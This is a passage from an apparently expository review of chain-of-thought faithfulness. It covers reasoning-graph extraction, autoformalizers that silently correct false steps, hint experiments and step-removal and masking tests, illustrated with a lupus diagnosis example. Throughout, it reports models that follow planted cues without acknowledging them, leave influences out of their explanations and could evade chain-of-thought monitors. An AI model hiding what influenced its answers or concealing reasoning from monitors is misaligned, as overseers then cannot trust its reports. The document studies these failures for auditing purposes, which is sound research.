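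Missed links could have inflated the share of unused errors, so the researchers checked 30 unused errors by hand. Only three had a path to the answer that the extractor had missed. In 12 cases the model had dropped the approach, in ten it had corrected the step, and in three it had rejected the assumption behind the step. The remaining two were irrelevant facts. A hand check of 153 steps that the judge had marked as errors found that 94 were clearly wrong, 29 were somewhat wrong and 30 were not errors. The finding that most errors are unused appears reliable, but the exact shares are not. For DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces, changing the annotator to GPT-5.1 left the unused share at about 89% but reduced the share leading to a wrong answer from 7.0% to 1.1%.

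Whether to prune therefore depends on what the auditor wants to know. A false claim that the model later withdrew can be ignored when checking whether the written argument for lupus is sound. But pruning would hide roughly four errors in five from an auditor measuring how often the model makes false medical claims. If the model wrote "lupus never causes fever", dropped the point and reached lupus by way of the rash, the false claim would do no harm here but could decide the next patient's diagnosis. A missing path in the graph also does not show that a step had no effect on the model, since the links describe only the text.

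Corrections raise a similar problem. When models explicitly corrected a step partway through their reasoning, 64% of the original steps were already correct, compared with 84% of the replacements. A pruned graph that contains only the replacement cannot show that the model abandoned a correct step.

A graph also needs to label assumptions. Some assumptions in a chain of thought are made to be refuted or to work through the options one at a time, and these two uses accounted for 41.9% of the *Assumption* nodes in Lee and colleagues' data. If the lupus trace had included "Suppose this is Lyme disease; then we would expect tick exposure", a graph without that label could record Lyme disease as a claim.

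### Links that the extractor adds

A language model used as an extractor was also trained on text about Lyme disease, so it may add the link from step 2 to step 4 that is missing from the lupus trace. The resulting graph has no off-path step, which makes the argument look tighter than it does in the trace. If the prompt includes the correct diagnosis, the extractor may also label vague sentences as evidence for it.

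In *Clinical Reasoning Graphs*, Patel repeated 20 extractions without the correct diagnosis to check whether supplying it had influenced the graphs. The final diagnosis was the same in all 20 graphs. On clinical content alone, graphs made with and without the correct diagnosis had a similarity of 0.514, which was higher than the similarity between repeated extractions under identical conditions. This is some reassurance that supplying the diagnosis did not greatly change the graphs, but similarity does not show the direction of a change. If it had added one link supporting the correct diagnosis to every graph, the scores would have barely moved. Counting such links with and without the diagnosis supplied would be a better test.

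The instructions to the extractor may matter more than the answer key. Patel's prompt requires every node to have at least one link and asks for at least as many links as nodes. It also requires the whole graph to be connected, unless the trace explicitly contains unrelated fragments of reasoning, but forbids the extractor to infer relationships that the trace does not state. These rules conflict if a trace mentions a finding and never uses it, as the lupus trace does with the fever. The extractor must either invent a link or leave the fever out, and in both cases the graph fails to show that the trace mentioned the fever without using it.

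Patel found no invented links in the 30 graphs checked by hand, so the extractor may have tended to omit findings that the model stated but did not use. The check could not have detected these omissions, because it measured recall by counting relationships in the trace, and an unused finding has no relationships to count. An auditor should therefore not treat the connectedness of these graphs as evidence that the model's reasoning was coherent.

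Merging repeated steps creates loops, which can also mislead because they make an early step appear to depend on a later one. Banfi and colleagues count such cases as skipped prerequisites and report that they are about 7% more common for hallucinated steps. Before merging, every link ran from an earlier step to a later one, so these skips may reflect repetition more than gaps in the reasoning.

### Tests with deliberately broken reasoning

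The most direct way to test whether an extractor repairs bad reasoning is to give it reasoning with a known fault. Researchers have done this in mathematics with *autoformalization*, which translates ordinary mathematical text into a language such as Lean, so that a computer can check the proofs. The output is more exact than a medical graph, but the translation must likewise preserve mistakes.

In *FaithformBench*, Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026) altered valid steps to make them invalid and had eight systems translate both versions. A program then tried to prove or refute each translation. If it proved the translation of an invalid step, the system had corrected the error while translating, which the researchers call a *silent correction*. All four systems specially trained for translation did this often, and those that were better at translating valid steps also corrected invalid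 ones more often. The four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.2, did it significantly less.

In one example, a step involved a real number x for which 3^x = 5. The researchers made the step false by changing a 45 to a 51. When a system called Kimina translated the altered step, it made x a natural number, although it had correctly used a real number for the original. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, and anything can be proved from an impossible premise, so the false step became provable. An auditor who received only the proof would have no reason to suspect an error.

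The method probably undercounts unfaithful translations. It misses a silent correction whenever the program fails to find a proof, and it cannot detect *semantic drift*, where a translation changes a statement's meaning without changing whether it is true. Cornish and colleagues give the extreme example of a system that translates every valid step as 0 = 0 and every invalid one as 0 = 1, which would pass the test while discarding all the content.

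In *Evaluating the Robustness of Proof Autoformalization in Lean 4*, Gui, Yang and Shi (2026) tested the translation of whole proofs using 2,637 small edits, such as changing the line 2x = 14 to 2x = 16 in a proof that starts from 2x + 3 = 17. A faithful translation into Lean would keep the 16. All seven models often restored the original instead, and in one of the two datasets they rarely followed edits made within the proofs. ProofFlow, one of the seven, builds a graph of the dependencies between steps before translating them, so building a graph first was not enough to preserve the edits.

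Some of the edits deleted the reason for a claim but kept the claim, which is the closest parallel to a missing link in a medical trace. Gui and colleagues counted a translation as faithful only if it left the claim unproved, because an auditor needs to see the gap. A translator that fills the gap improves the proof but makes it a less accurate record of the original reasoning.

An extractor can also change which steps seem to matter. *ProofFlow* (2025) describes a proof in which the third step uses the result of the second. When the researchers turned off the part of their system that enforces such dependencies, the translation proved the third step from the first, without using the second. The proof was valid, but the second step, which the original argument needed, had become off-path.

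Mistakes by people produced a similar result. *LeanSide* (2026) tested a system that translates students' proofs into Lean as they work. Experts judged about 2% of correct steps (18 of 1,038) to be unfaithfully translated, compared with about 19% of incorrect steps (22 of 117). Twelve cases came from small slips, such as a missing transpose that left two matrices with incompatible dimensions. The prompt had told the system to preserve the student's meaning even when it was wrong, but when Lean rejected the literal translation, the system kept revising it until Lean accepted it, which removed the student's error.

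The rate of unfaithful translation was 3.5% over all 1,155 steps, but it was about 11 times as high for incorrect steps as for correct ones. The 98.4% precision of the clinical graphs could hide a similar difference, because Patel did not report accuracy separately for sound and unsound reasoning. Medical extractors do not have to satisfy Lean, but requiring every node to have a link may similarly push them to make the reasoning neater than it was.

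An auditor could easily run the same kind of test on a medical extractor. The auditor would write three versions of the lupus trace, one with the false claim that a rash after sun exposure points to Lyme disease, one without step 5, and one with the overstated claim that the lack of a known tick bite rules out Lyme disease. A faithful extractor would reproduce each flaw in the corresponding graph.

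## Influences that are not written and written steps that have no effect

Even a perfect graph of the lupus trace lacks the referring doctor's note, and it may include steps that made no difference to the answer. Researchers change the prompt to look for influences missing from the trace, and change the trace to look for steps that have no effect.

### Hint experiments

A researcher can test whether traces leave out influences by adding a cue to the prompt. In a hint experiment, the model answers a question once without the cue and once with it. The cue points to a particular answer, usually a wrong one. If the model switches to that answer, the researcher counts the cue as an influence and checks whether the trace mentions that influence. In the lupus case, the cue is the doctor's note. If the model answers "Lyme disease" without the note and "lupus" with it, a trace that never mentions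 the note omits what changed the answer.

Young's *Lie to Me* (2026) traces the method to Turpin and colleagues, who showed in 2023 that cues such as an answer attributed to an expert shifted models' answers without appearing in the chain-of-thought. In 2025, Chen and colleagues applied the method to reasoning models and found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged only 25% of the hints that had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 39%.

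Young repeated the experiment with 12 open-weight reasoning models and 498 multiple-choice questions. Each model answered every question without a hint and then with each of six hints, all pointing to the same wrong answer. The five hints that add text to the prompt produced 10,276 switches to the hinted answer. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these switches. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and model size explained little of the difference.

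Young also used a second classifier, which searched for keywords and sent only the unmatched traces to a panel of three language models. The two classifiers often disagreed:

| What the hint tells the model | Acknowledged, by Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, by keywords and panel |
|---|---|---|
| It gave this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| An expert believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
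| Tags in the prompt list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The expert's opinion is the hint most like the doctor's note, and it is also the one on which the keyword rules and Claude Sonnet 4 disagree most. The keyword rules accept any trace that contains a phrase such as "the professor believes", while Claude Sonnet 4 had to decide whether the trace depended on the hint. Many traces probably mention the expert and then argue for the answer on other grounds. A graph of such a trace would have a node for the expert's opinion but no path from it to the answer, so an auditor who removed steps that don't lead to the answer would delete the only sign of the influence.

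Differences in method also make it hard to compare studies. DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 74.8% of the hints in Young's experiment, almost twice the figure Chen and colleagues reported. Young suggests that the hints in the newer experiment were more explicit, that its judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement, and that the model may have changed since the earlier study.

### Misleading cues in medical questions

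Linzmayer and Elhadad (2026), in *Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering*, added one misleading sentence to each of 8,627 medical questions. One version of the sentence made a false clinical claim in favor of a wrong answer, and the other only asserted that the wrong answer was correct. The assertion was more persuasive for all three models tested. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong answer 49% of the time after an assertion and 21% of the time after a false claim.

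The effect depended on who seemed to be speaking. An assertion raised GPT-5.4's rate of choosing the wrong answer by 71 percentage points when it came from an authority and by 4 points when it came from the patient. A referring doctor is an authority, although "suspects lupus" is a weaker claim than saying lupus is correct.

Linzmayer and Elhadad then checked 1,153 of the questions, using cues with no stated source, to see where the models mentioned them. The traces of the two open models, a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b, mentioned the cue 81% to 98% of the time. The visible responses mentioned cues much less often, especially when the cue was a bare assertion. GPT-5.4's responses omitted bare assertions 87% of the time, and in 61% of those cases the model had chosen the wrong answer.

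This is a problem for anyone auditing a closed model, because they can't see its trace. Another language model, given guidance on what to look for, caught 78% of the corrupted decisions from an open model's trace. It caught at most 32% from any model's visible response. Both figures are for a 5% false alarm rate. An elicited path is part of the visible response, so it may well have the same weakness.

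Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, found that three closed models also often left an influence out of their explanations. They took 100 medical exam questions and added a line to each that named a wrong option as correct. ChatGPT-5 chose that option 74% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 80% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 85%. Claude's explanations mentioned the added line in about half of these tests, while the other two models' almost never did. Software counted the mentions by searching for set phrases, so it may have missed subtle ones.

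Comparing the path with a reference doesn't show whether the doctor's note settled the diagnosis, because the link from the rash to lupus is true either way. A medical knowledge graph contains a true link to most plausible diagnoses, so a model that defers to the doctor can nearly always find one to cite.

### What an unmentioned influence shows

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that an explanation that doesn't mention a hint may be incomplete rather than unfaithful, because a model does much of its computation in parallel and any account in words must leave things out. This is a fair point about the trace as a whole, but an auditor who wants to know whether the model deferred to the doctor needs that fact, and an otherwise accurate explanation without it is misleading.

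A model can leave out a cue that influenced it and still write steps that contribute to its answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that models write sentences that help them reach an answer, and that mentioning a cue often doesn't help. The cue can still affect which sentences they write.

Linzmayer and Elhadad tested this idea on 40 traces in which the small DeepSeek model had adopted the wrong answer without mentioning the cue. They cut each trace at regular intervals, attached the part before the cut to the same question without the cue, and had the model finish it 30 times. Any shift toward the wrong answer had to come from the text already written. The model chose the wrong answer half the time once it had about 35% of the trace with false clinical claims, and about 72% with bare assertions. The study did not include a comparison with traces written without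 a cue, so the later rise may partly reflect how models normally settle on an answer.

In the lupus case, the doctor's note could have led the model to look for reasons to dismiss Lyme disease, and so to write step 5. If the answer then depended on step 5, deleting that step would change the diagnosis, and an auditor would correctly conclude that the step mattered. But the auditor would still not know that the model wrote it because of the note.

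Hint experiments also test only the cue that the researcher planted. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) points to unfaithful reasoning without any planted cue, such as a model that answers "yes" to both "Is X greater than Y?" and "Is Y greater than X?" An auditor can delete the doctor's note and rerun the model, but must first suspect that the note might have influenced the answer.

### Removing one step at a time

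Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, look for idle steps by deleting sentences. They ask a model to reason step by step, split its visible reasoning into sentences and give the question back with one sentence missing. *Necessity* is the share of sentences whose removal changes the answer. They also give the question back with only one sentence, and *sufficiency* is the share of sentences that recover the original answer in this way. The two combine into one score:

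score = necessity × (1 − sufficiency)

If removing two of six sentences changes the answer, and one sentence is enough to recover it, the score is 0.33 × 0.83, or about 0.28. A score near 0 is supposed to mean that the answer doesn't depend on the individual steps.

Necessity varied enormously among the 16 models and six tasks:

| Model | Sentiment of reviews | School mathematics | Medical exam questions |
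|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14.8% | 4.8% | 1.7% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 10.8% | 3.6% | 4.0% |
| Grok-4 reasoning | 1.4% | 15.7% | 48% |
| Nemotron-Ultra | 6.4% | 88.7% | 73.2% |
| o4-mini | 88.3% | 87.5% | 24.4% |

The latest version of the paper sorts the results into three modes. In *genuine reasoning*, writing out the steps improves accuracy and individual steps matter. In *scaffolding*, writing helps but no particular step matters much. In *decoration*, writing doesn't help and no particular step matters much. Basu and Chakraborty conclude that reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, a form of training that rewards successful attempts, best predicts genuine reasoning. But they classify Grok-4 as lacking this training partly because of how it behaved in their tests, which makes the argument circular.

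The high necessity figures are doubtful. When o4-mini received a review and one sentence of its reasoning, it gave its original answer only 1.6% of the time, whereas random guessing between the two options, "positive" and "negative", would have matched it 50% of the time. Empty or unreadable replies are a likelier explanation than reliance on the missing sentences, and they would also raise the necessity figures.

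The medical results show a similar warning sign. Gemini 2.5 Pro had a necessity of 64.6% but answered only 41.6% of the questions correctly. Basu and Chakraborty say the model really did reach wrong conclusions, yet it scored 89% in Afolabi and colleagues' sample from the same question set. An earlier software mistake had produced the same combination of high necessity and low accuracy. On a task of sorting news by topic, Claude at first had 73% necessity and 27% accuracy. After Basu and Chakraborty corrected how the software read its answers, the figures were 3.5% and 86%. Their protocol lacks a simple control, which would be to give each model its complete reasoning back and count how often the answer changes anyway.

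Low necessity is also hard to interpret. The model gets the whole question again, so it can solve the problem from scratch. Basu and Chakraborty's medical example counts the sentence that states the diagnosis as a step. If a researcher deleted step 3 of the lupus trace but left "The answer is lupus" in place, the model could copy the answer.

Afolabi and colleagues ran a different removal test. They took one reasoning step at a time, redacted the material it covered from the question, and asked the model again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. The test measures whether the model needed a particular finding in the case, but not whether it used the sentence it wrote about that finding.

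### Steps that back each other up

Even a perfectly run removal test can miss a step that the model used. Suppose the lupus trace also cited a blood test that was enough for the diagnosis, and the model used both the test and the argument from the rash. If either step is deleted, the other still supports the diagnosis and the answer stays the same. Both steps therefore appear to have no effect, although deleting them together might change the answer.

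Basu and Chakraborty reply that this would require an absurd amount of redundancy. They argue that if a model has k independent routes to its answer, removing one step disrupts at most 1/k of them, so necessity should be at most 1/k. They infer from GPT-5.4's 0.1% necessity on reviews that it would need at least 1,000 routes.

If necessity is at most 1/k, then k is at most 1/necessity, so 1,000 is the maximum number of routes, not the minimum. The lupus example shows that two independent routes are enough to make necessity zero, because removing any one step leaves the other route intact.

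Removing steps in groups would help, but the number of possible groups grows quickly with the number of steps. Six steps can form 63 groups, and 20 can form more than a million. An auditor could use the graph to choose which groups to test, for instance by deleting all the steps on one path to the answer and then all the steps on every path. If the model still gives the same answer after the whole trace is deleted, it didn't need the trace to reach that answer, though it may still have used it.

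### Whether hard tasks make traces more informative

Some researchers expect traces to be more reliable on difficult problems. A model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. If a problem needs more than that, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, so the written steps are part of the computation. On an easy problem, the model can compute the answer internally and write a justification afterward.

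Emmons and colleagues developed this argument in 2025 and tested it on Google's Gemini models. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, similarly reports in its *Progress Report June-August 2025* that when a model needed its chain-of-thought to use a clue, the text almost always contained enough information for an automated monitor to detect the clue.

Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, repeated Emmons and colleagues' experiment with 11 models from six families. A simple hint gave the wrong answer outright. A complex hint hid it in a calculation, such as "the letter (X + D) mod 4", where A is 0, B is 1 and so on. X + D is 23 + 3 = 26, which leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 4, so the hint points to C.

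Every model silently followed simple hints more often than it chose the same wrong answer without a hint. The increase ranged from 3 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b to 38 for GPT-5.5. Part of GPT-5.5's increase may arise because OpenAI provides summaries instead of raw reasoning. With complex hints, the largest increase was only 5 points. Models rarely followed these hints, and when they did, they usually wrote out the calculation.

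Dhoot and Hao acknowledge that this doesn't show that the models can't hide the influence, because they may just have been unable or unwilling to decode the hint. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could multiply large numbers without writing anything down, while most of the other models could not. Models that could decode a hint silently still usually mentioned it, with concealment below 30% in every combination of model and task. This openness seems to be a habit that training against monitors could remove.

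The doctor's note is a simple hint because the model needs no calculation to understand it. Even if the diagnosis is hard enough to require a long trace, the model can leave the note out of that trace. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) tested this situation in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, using difficult diagnoses and ordinary details of the case in place of hints.

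They deleted one detail at a time, such as the patient's sex, and sampled at least 1,000 traces with and without it for each case they scored. Let p₁ be how often the model gives the correct answer with the detail, and p₀ how often it does so without it. The detail must have influenced at least this share of the correct answers:

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

The same formula works for the doctor's note. If the model answers "lupus" in 80% of runs with the note and 50% without it, the note influenced at least 30/80, or 37.5%, of the "lupus" answers. If the note appears as a reason in only 15% of the traces behind those answers, it appears at most 40% as often as it should. The calculation can't identify which traces omit a real influence. The 37.5% is a minimum because the note may also have influenced some answers that would have been "lupus" without it.

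Bürger and colleagues looked at cases where Qwen3-8B had less than a 1% chance of giving the correct answer without a trace, to rule out answers it had already worked out internally. On thyroid diagnoses, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the model's correct answers, and a record entry labeled "query on thyroxine" (a thyroid hormone) influenced at least 24%. The traces almost never used either as a reason. On a second medical dataset, the model's traces also underreported the influence of age and sex.

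A detail might still change the final answer without changing the written reasoning. To check, Bürger and colleagues took traces written without the detail and cut them off where the model had settled on an answer. They then added the detail to the prompt, kept the shortened trace fixed and asked for the answer. This produced only about 7% of the full effect for sex and 14% for the thyroxine entry. Both details therefore affected the answer mainly by changing what the model wrote, although the text didn't present them as reasons.

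These results are strong evidence that a model can need its trace even when the trace omits something that influenced the model. However, the models were small, with at most 31 billion parameters, and a patient's sex can be a legitimate consideration in thyroid disease. Bürger and colleagues expect traces to be more reliable when an influence takes long reasoning to process, such as a complex hint that the model must decode. But many of the influences that worry a medical auditor, including a colleague's opinion and the patient's sex, race or insurance status, take only a few words to state and no calculation to use.

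## Whether the links match the model's own: tests that remove or mask steps

Removing a step and checking the final answer tests only the link between that step and the answer. A reasoning graph also has arrows between intermediate steps. In the lupus trace, step 4 introduces Lyme disease and step 5 dismisses it. If the arrow from step 4 to step 5 describes the model's own reasoning and not only the text, interfering with step 4 should change what the model writes at step 5.

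The size of that change is the measured reliance of step 5 on step 4. This measurement depends on how the researcher interferes with the earlier step and on what counts as a change in the later one. Researchers have made both choices in several ways, and their methods can give different results for the same pair of steps.

### Four ways to measure reliance

The simplest test follows from Levy and colleagues' definition of dependence: delete a candidate step c and have the model write the target step t again. In symbols, t relies on c if

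M(q, steps 1 to t − 1) ≉ M(q, steps 1 to t − 1 without c)

Here q is the question, M is the next step the model writes, and ≉ means the two versions differ in meaning. A language model rated their similarity on a ten-point scale. The researchers counted ratings of 2 or less as a change and ratings of 8 or more as no change, and excluded those in between. The audited model always chose its most probable next token, so random variation could not produce a difference.

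The candidate can't be the step directly before the target, because the model would just write the deleted step again. This test therefore could not examine the link between steps 5 and 6 of the lupus trace. The test also gives only a yes-or-no result. If the model is choosing between two continuations, a deletion that cuts the probability of the original one from 90% to 55% registers as no effect, while a drop from 51% to 49% registers as reliance.

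Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, measure probabilities instead, by having the model rewrite the rest of the trace many times. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and 20 traces from hard mathematics problems. To test step i, they cut the trace just after it and let the model continue 100 times, then cut it just before step i and did the same. They then searched each continuation for a sentence that meant the same as the later step j:

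reliance of j on i = P(j appears, given i) − P(j appears, given a different sentence in place of i)

The second probability is calculated only from continuations whose first sentence differs in meaning from step i, because a paraphrase of step i would show little about the effect of removing it. A sentence counts as different if its embedding has a cosine similarity below 0.8 with that of step i. The published pseudocode for step-to-step scores omits this filter, so some of the reported values may have been calculated without it.

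In one trace, the model had to work out how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a book. The calculation "So, the difference is 187 − 98 = 89" made the remark "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" more likely (a score of 0.24). Adding up the 4s made a later decision to recheck them less likely (a score of −0.22). A firm total might discourage a recheck, but a graph of premises and conclusions has no arrow for that kind of influence.

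Resampling captures the total effect of a step, including any effect that passes through the steps in between, since the model rewrites those too. To get closer to the direct effect, Bogdan and colleagues also used masking. A model draws on earlier tokens through a mechanism called attention. The researchers left the text unchanged but blocked all attention from later tokens to step i. They then compared the model's predictions for each token of step j with its normal predictions, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

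KL = Σ P(w) × ln(P(w) / Q(w))

P(w) is the normal probability of the next token w, Q(w) is its probability under masking, and the sum runs over all possible tokens. The divergence is 0 if masking makes no difference. The score for steps i and j is the logarithm of the divergence, averaged over the tokens of step j. It measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether step i had made step j more or less likely. It also doesn't isolate the direct effect of step i on step j. The model processes the steps in between without access to step i too, so its internal representations of them may change even though their words don't.

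Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026), in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measure something narrower: how much less likely the exact words of a step become when something earlier is missing. Their method, AttriCoT, starts from the average log probability of the n tokens in step t:

L(t) = (1/n) × Σ ln P(token k of step t, given all the text before it)

It then fits a linear model, in which presentᵢ is 1 if item i is in the text and 0 if the researchers removed it:

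L(t) ≈ γ + Σ βᵢ × presentᵢ

The coefficient βᵢ is the measured reliance of step t on item i. In the default version, the researchers remove one item at a time and put no penalty on large coefficients. There are then exactly as many distinct measurements as unknowns, so the fit amounts to subtraction:

βᵢ = L(t) with everything present − L(t) without item i

A second version also removes random pairs of items, so the fitting step is no longer redundant, but this barely improved the results. AttriCoT's items are usually paragraphs and include parts of the prompt, so an auditor could use the method to measure how much step 5 of the lupus trace relies on the referring doctor's note.

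AttriCoT also uses much less compute than resampling. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and about 4,200 tokens. Resampling one trace takes roughly 30 million tokens, with 100 continuations per sentence, each about half a trace long on average. AttriCoT generates no new text and needs one pass through the model for each item it removes.

### The methods on a three-step example

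Suppose the lupus trace contained only steps 3, 5 and 6: the rash points to lupus, Lyme disease is unlikely, and the answer is lupus. Suppose also that the model's only possible answers are lupus and Lyme disease, that each is a single token, and that deleting a step and masking it have the same effect:

| Steps available to the model | Probability of "lupus" at step 6 |
|---|---|
| 3 and 5 | 0.80 |
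| 5 only | 0.60 |
| 3 only | 0.40 |
| Neither | 0.10 |

Under AttriCoT, step 6's reliance on step 3 is ln 0.80 − ln 0.60 = 0.29, and its reliance on step 5 is ln 0.80 − ln 0.40 = 0.69. The KL divergence for step 3 is 0.8 × ln(0.8/0.6) + 0.2 × ln(0.2/0.4) = 0.09, and for step 5 it is 0.33. Deleting step 3 and regenerating the answer shows no reliance on it, because "lupus" is still the more likely answer.

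For resampling, suppose that 78 of 100 continuations end in lupus when the model keeps step 3. When it regenerates the reasoning from step 3 onward, 40 continuations open with a different idea, and 20 of those end in lupus. Step 3 then scores 0.78 − 0.50 = 0.28. If the figures for step 5 are 80 of 100 and 30 of 50, it scores 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20.

| Method | Reliance on step 3 | Reliance on step 5 |
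|---|---|---|
| Delete and regenerate | None | Not testable |
| Masking (KL divergence) | 0.09 | 0.33 |
| AttriCoT | 0.29 | 0.69 |
| Resampling | 0.28 | 0.20 |

Masking and AttriCoT rank step 5 first, while resampling ranks step 3 first. Both rankings can be right, because without the remark about the rash the model may never dismiss Lyme disease, and only resampling includes that indirect effect. But even the order of the resampling scores is uncertain, since with these counts each score has a standard error of about 0.08 or 0.09. Bogdan and colleagues list some influences as small as 0.06, which are hard to distinguish from zero with samples of this size.

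The example also shows a limit of the linear model. If the two effects added up, removing both steps would lower the probability of "lupus" to 0.30. It actually falls to 0.10, because each step partly makes up for the loss of the other.

### Comparing measured reliance with the links in the text

Human readers are poor at predicting the results of deletion tests. In Levy and colleagues' experiment, they scored 29%, where guessing would give 25%. The 50 questions came from 30 traces that DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 wrote for 15 school mathematics problems. As a hint, each question also showed the beginning of the step that the model wrote in place of the target after the deletion.

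All 80 participants had at least a bachelor's degree, and their scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Neither a scientific education nor frequent use of AI made a significant difference to their scores, and people who took longer over a question did no better.

Readers often agreed with each other and were still wrong. On 25 of the questions, at least half of the participants chose the same step. In the latest version of the paper, from August 2025, the introduction, results and discussion give the accuracy of these majority choices as 40%, or ten right answers. The abstract gives 42%, which is impossible for 25 questions because it would mean ten and a half right answers.

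Ten out of 25 is also weak evidence about crowds in general. With so few questions, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 60%, and recruiting more people to answer the same questions would not narrow that range. Participants scored 38% on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 21% on Qwen-3's, which is worse than guessing, but this difference is also uncertain because each model had only about 25 questions.

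Lee and colleagues made the comparison with graphs instead of people. They calculated masking scores for two models, Qwen2.5-32B and QwQ-32B, on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions. They then used the scores to predict the arrows in their *ReasoningFlow* graphs, which a language model had drawn from the text. A high score for a pair of steps counted as predicting an arrow between them.

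The masking scores predicted the arrows better than chance, but a much simpler rule, linking each step to the one or more steps directly before it, did about as well. This was true for both models and both sets of questions. The scores therefore contained little information about the arrows beyond how close together the steps were.

Annotation errors in the graphs could have caused the mismatch, so Lee and colleagues examined 30 pairs of steps that had extremely high masking scores but no arrow between them. In seven pairs (23.3%), the graph should have had an arrow. In the other 23 (76.7%), the text connected the two steps only through other steps or not at all. They conclude that the mismatch is real and not a result of bad annotation.

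That conclusion is reasonable, but the check doesn't show how large the mismatch is. The 23 cases don't separate pairs of steps that a reader would connect indirectly from pairs with no visible connection. In the lupus trace, step 1 mentions joint pain, step 4 says that Lyme disease causes it, and step 5 dismisses Lyme disease. If masking step 1 changed step 5, the pair would count as a mismatch, even though a reader would also connect the two through step 4. The sample also came from the top 0.01% of scores, or about ten pairs in a typical mathematics trace from QwQ-32B, so it is weak evidence about ordinary links.

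Two features of the comparison may have helped the simple rule. First, the researchers told the language model, in the prompt for drawing the arrows, that a link's source is usually close to its destination. This may well be true, but it could have led the model to miss distant links. Second, they used the version of the masking score that averages logarithms. When Wei and colleagues tested a similar score with and without the logarithm, the version without it was better at finding influential steps for all four of their models. A better score might have beaten the simple rule, though nobody has reported trying it on these graphs.

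Wei and colleagues also asked language models to name the dependencies. They showed a model the trace up to a certain point and asked it to rank the earlier parts that had been most important for generating the last one. They tried this with the model that had written the trace, the much larger GPT-OSS-120B and, in some cases, a related model without the same reasoning training.

To compare the answers with AttriCoT's, they removed the top-ranked part, then the top two, and so on up to a fifth of the earlier text. At each stage, they recorded how far the average log probability of the target's original words had fallen. The score is the area under the resulting curve, so a ranking does well if removing its first few choices quickly makes the original words unlikely. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems:

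| Model that wrote the trace | AttriCoT | KL divergence | Best prompted model |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 231.0 | 195.6 | 135.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 216.7 | 181.8 | 153.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 138.6 | 123.4 | 62.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 166.6 | 161.3 | 72.1 |

Wei and colleagues say AttriCoT is 70% to 165% better than prompting on this dataset. By their figures, it is 41% to 131% better than the best prompted model in each row. It beats the better version of the KL score by only 3% to 19%, and on one set of logic puzzles the KL score was slightly ahead for Qwen3-8B.

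The measure strongly favors AttriCoT. AttriCoT ranks parts of the text by how much the log probability falls when each is missing on its own, and the test measures how much it falls when several are missing. The prompted models had to guess which parts were important from the meaning of the text, without being told that "important" meant "makes these exact words more probable". Giving GPT-OSS-120B one worked example from AttriCoT's results raised its score by 25% to 50%, depending on which model wrote the trace. Part of that gain may have come from learning how long a list to write.

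The comparison shows that understanding an argument is not enough to predict which deletions will disrupt its wording. It does not show that the prompted models misunderstood the argument. The result is still a warning for auditors, because many extractors also rely on a language model to name the links.

### Why removal can mislead

Deleting a sentence leaves a text that the model would probably never have written, and the model may react to the gap itself. In one of Levy and colleagues' problems, a dance class has 20 students, four take contemporary dance, and a quarter of the rest take jazz. The researchers deleted the line that says 16 students are left. The number was still in the text, because the next line mentioned "these remaining 16 students". But instead of calculating 25% of 16, the model wrote a question about what "remaining" referred to. Most participants correctly chose the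 deleted line, which is part of the argument. The test doesn't show whether the model had been using that line or was only reacting to its absence.

Masking has a similar weakness, since it makes the model work in a way it never encountered in training, as Bogdan and colleagues acknowledge. Resampling avoids this problem because the model writes every word itself, but the sentence that replaces the old one has effects of its own. If the model replaced the remark about the rash with "The referring doctor suspects lupus", the answer might stay the same for a new reason.

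Resampling also works worst on steps that the earlier text nearly determines, which might be the ones an auditor most wants to test. The model writes much the same sentence each time, so few of the 100 continuations open with anything different. Bogdan and colleagues warn that scores become unreliable with fewer than about ten such continuations. They found that resampling produced a different sentence less often for calculations than for plans or expressions of doubt. A medical inference that follows closely from the clinical findings would probably also vary little.

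Repetition can hide a link. In one of the school problems, Charleston has four times as many sheep as Seattle, which has 20. The target step was "So if Seattle is 20, then Charleston would be 4 multiplied by 20." Most participants said that it relied on an earlier step that gave this ratio. Their answer counted as wrong because deleting that step changed nothing. But the model had repeated the ratio in the sentence just before the target, and the prompt also contained it. The participants had correctly identified a fact that the target uses, and the test showed only that the model did not need that copy of it.

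This problem is probably severe in Levy and colleagues' data. In a short school problem, the prompt contains every number the model starts with, so deleting a step that restates one of them removes no information. The steps that pass the test will therefore often be ones that organize the work. On a harder problem, many intermediate results exist only in the trace, so deleting them should matter more. Readers might do better on such problems, so the 29% may not apply to long medical or scientific traces.

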